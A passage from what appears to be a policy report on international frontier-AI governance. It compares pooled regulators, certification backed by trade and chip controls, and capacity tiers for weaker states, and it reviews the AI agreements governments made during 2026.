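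The EU's AI Office is the closest working example, although it serves 27 mostly rich countries. Other regional plans concern data and skills more than frontier models. The International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a May 2025 agreement between South-East Asian countries, the Gulf states and China on data security and shared skills programmes, and a partnership between the EU and the Smart Africa Alliance on secure networks and African-owned data governance. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), but the Nordic and Baltic governments are among the best able to act alone.

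If the host country joined the pool, shared inspectors could visit its data centres. Its government would earn rent and taxes from those sites while its neighbours bore part of the risk, so it might resist closing one that failed inspection. The shared regulator would therefore need the legal power to act without that government's agreement. BCCI's college of supervisors had no such power and only shared information.

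A frontier developer's home country is harder to include in the pool. Its specialists would outnumber everyone else's and could dominate the pool, and the developer would object to showing unreleased models to officials from ten governments.

### Certification backed by trade and chips

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would assess whether a country has adopted the international standards in law and can reliably enforce them. To assess enforcement, they point to the Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries on 11 outcomes of their anti-money-laundering work as well as on their laws. This approach would make mock compliance harder than counting adopted rules does.

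Their sample standard would require each country to license three things:

- Models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. Developers would file details of the training in advance and have the model evaluated for risk.
- Companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems are secure.
- Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 high-end chips. Operators would have to account for their chips, protect models from theft, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

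The numbers are consistent. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so at full speed they would reach the model threshold of 10²⁴ operations in a million seconds, or less than 12 days. But that threshold dates from 2023 and is a tenth of the EU's, so it would now cover many ordinary models. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it.

Other governments would enforce the scheme by refusing imports of AI products whose supply chain includes an uncertified country, and they could stop exporting advanced chips to that country. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

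The proposal can also require a country to enforce the rules as a condition of its certificate. Normally, every government hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this condition, a government that wants to spare the violator would have to get the rules changed or lose its own certificate. But if one important market left, others could follow and reduce the scheme to its weaker, voluntary form.

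If a government without a strong regulator asked, the organisation's staff would also monitor companies in that country directly, while the government kept the power to penalise them. Sharing one group of inspectors would be cheaper than building many, and an outside inspector is more credible. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared self-inspection to a lift whose safety notice said that the owner of the house had inspected it.

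Of the seven schemes, this one fits the host country best. International staff would inspect its three data centres, so its own specialists could run the incident desk and follow up failures. If the government protected a careless operator, the country would lose its certificate and then the supply of chips that its whole data centre business depends on.

The user country does worse. It would have to pass laws to license models, companies and data centres that it doesn't have. Until it did, a local firm that built a crop-advice app on a certified foreign model could not sell it abroad. If enforcement were compulsory, its customs officers would also have to work out which imports contained AI from uncertified countries, which few rich countries could do. A simple remedy would be to automatically certify countries without frontier activity and excuse them from the import checks.

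The home country's developer would worry that inspectors might leak its methods. Trager and colleagues reduce that risk by leaving inspections to national regulators that are strong enough. A harder problem arises if the home country is the United States, because no group of countries could cut off American AI and chips without hurting itself more. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Certification would therefore put the most pressure on hosts and small exporters, and the least on the countries that produce most frontier models.

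### Arguments for and against capacity tiers

A government that accepts duties it cannot perform must either admit failure or pretend to comply. Supporters of capacity tiers argue that a shorter list of duties removes the reason to pretend. One objection is that Nigeria, Angola and Vietnam left Basel rules unenforced largely because they were unwilling to act, which a shorter list would not have changed. A shorter list would still make unwillingness easier to see, because a host country that has five specialists and has to carry out only three inspections cannot blame a missed one on a shortage of staff.

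Lighter duties also free scarce specialists for more useful work, such as helping a hospital choose a safe diagnostic system instead of rereading foreign test reports. But officials learn to judge models by testing them, and a country that never does so will depend on foreign evaluators indefinitely. Joint tests partly address this problem by letting a small team practise alongside a larger team on the same model.

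Critics worry most that tiers would create regulatory havens. Defenders of tiers reply that large markets can regulate any model sold in them, but such regulation does little about rented data centres, published weights or models that companies use only in-house. Some governments also keep rules light by choice. President Javier Milei told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Argentina would not regulate pre-emptively and would give companies operating AI agents limited liability and tax incentives (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). A capacity tier would let a government with that policy justify it by citing limited capacity.

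Tiers can also reward countries for keeping their capacity low. Under the rule that exempts countries with fewer than ten specialists, the host country could hire four more people and still have to run only an incident desk. If it hired a tenth specialist, it would have to meet the full list of obligations, which takes 44 people, so its finance ministry might oppose that hire. Smaller steps between tiers would soften the jump, and a limit of, say, five years in the lower tier would give the government a reason to keep hiring. But the limit works only if it isn't extended, and countries in the customs agreement routinely get extensions.

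Someone also has to measure capacity, and every possible assessor has an interest in the result. A government will understate its abilities if a low score brings lighter duties, and overstate them if a high score brings a certificate. Rival powers may score each other's allies too low. An international assessor would be more neutral, but it would depend on its largest funders. Counts of data centres, chips and developers are easier to verify than judgments of a regulator's competence, which is another advantage of tying duties to AI activity.

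The last objection is that duties often protect people only in combination, like a bank's internal model and the backstops that limit it. If the lower tier dropped data centre inspections but kept incident reports, and thieves copied a model from the host country, only the operator that had failed to guard it could report the theft. Each tier should therefore contain complete sets of duties. If a country cannot perform all the duties that go with hosting frontier models, lending it inspectors or keeping the models elsewhere is safer than letting it perform only some of them.

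### What countries may want in return

Most governments had no part in writing the existing rules. Stauffacher cites a 2024 UN report finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He predicts that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the rules look like an attempt by countries with the technology to keep it from others.

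His answer is a bargain in which countries accept the floor and get access to AI in return. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article IV promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up weapons. He adds that many developing countries think the promise was poorly kept, so the AI version needs money and early results. He proposes three kinds of access:

- help with adapting open models to local languages, legal systems, farming and health care
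- regional computing centres, shared in the way that European physicists share the CERN laboratory
- fully open models, which development banks would fund as public infrastructure

The hypothetical user country would gain most from adapted models and training, which cost little and rarely involve the most dangerous systems. The host country would want a reliable supply of chips, and the home country would want to keep its secrets and avoid competition from the countries it helps.

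Access and safety can conflict, because a government that shares an open model can no longer control who removes its safeguards. In the Paris Declaration, developers acknowledged that risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models. A workable rule would be to share older open models freely but exclude from the deal any that cross the danger level. Poorer countries may see that as second-rate access.

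Countries also want a say in the rules. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but told the UN in September 2026 that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo both linked AI to their minerals, which could give them some bargaining power. The Congolese prime minister also backed a proposed fund for building capacity. Nigeria's government was more sceptical of the emphasis on danger, and its vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

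Voting rules determine how much influence each member has. Trager and colleagues list several ways to keep powerful countries involved, including votes weighted by economic output, permanent seats and decisions by consensus, which in practice favours the powerful. The IAEA's board reserves ten seats for the states currently most advanced in nuclear technology. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental, social and economic groups equal voting power. An AI organisation could reserve seats for frontier countries and require that most of the other members also agree to decisions. This would stop the home country from imposing rules on the user country, and the user country from voting itself access to the home country's secrets.

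Such a board would be a large concession from the countries that now do most of the drafting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that child safety commitments in the summer of 2026 included a move towards a harmonised framework "among advanced economies". France, which hosted the talks, involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners.

### What governments agreed in 2026

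Governments signed several texts on AI during 2026, but none is a treaty that imposes safety duties on frontier developers. As of February, 91 countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose initiatives include a "Trusted AI Commons" and workforce development, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations counted delegations from 163 countries, so the Dialogue came much closer to including every country than the Basel Committee ever has. But it produced a summary by its two chairs and no commitments. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs saw agreement that countries need "capacity, not access alone", and that gaps in technical and institutional capacity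 affect which countries can govern AI. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that the summary notes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. The summary therefore supports assistance in general, but it doesn't settle who would pay or which duties would be delayed until countries received it.

Ten days later, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes the organization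 as oriented towards developing countries, with a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The organization could help weak regulators, but it could also force them to choose whose evaluations to trust if Chinese and Western testers use different methods.

On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova, and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and "trusted evaluation" for countries in all regions. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This institution would resemble Trager and colleagues' organisation,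 but without the trade penalties. The United States and China did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Incident reporting thus has support from rivals who agree on little else. It is also the only task in the example that all three invented countries could do with their current staff.

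Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Declaration in November. Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed alongside Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The text supports that criticism, since it contains no penalty and developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

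Neither the September appeal nor the Paris Declaration gives countries with weak regulators lighter duties. Their signatories offer weaker regulators shared results and expertise, which points towards reliance and assistance more than capacity tiers. Governments still disagree about how uniform the rules should be. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, while Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards. The second UN Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Switzerland will host a further summit in Geneva that June.
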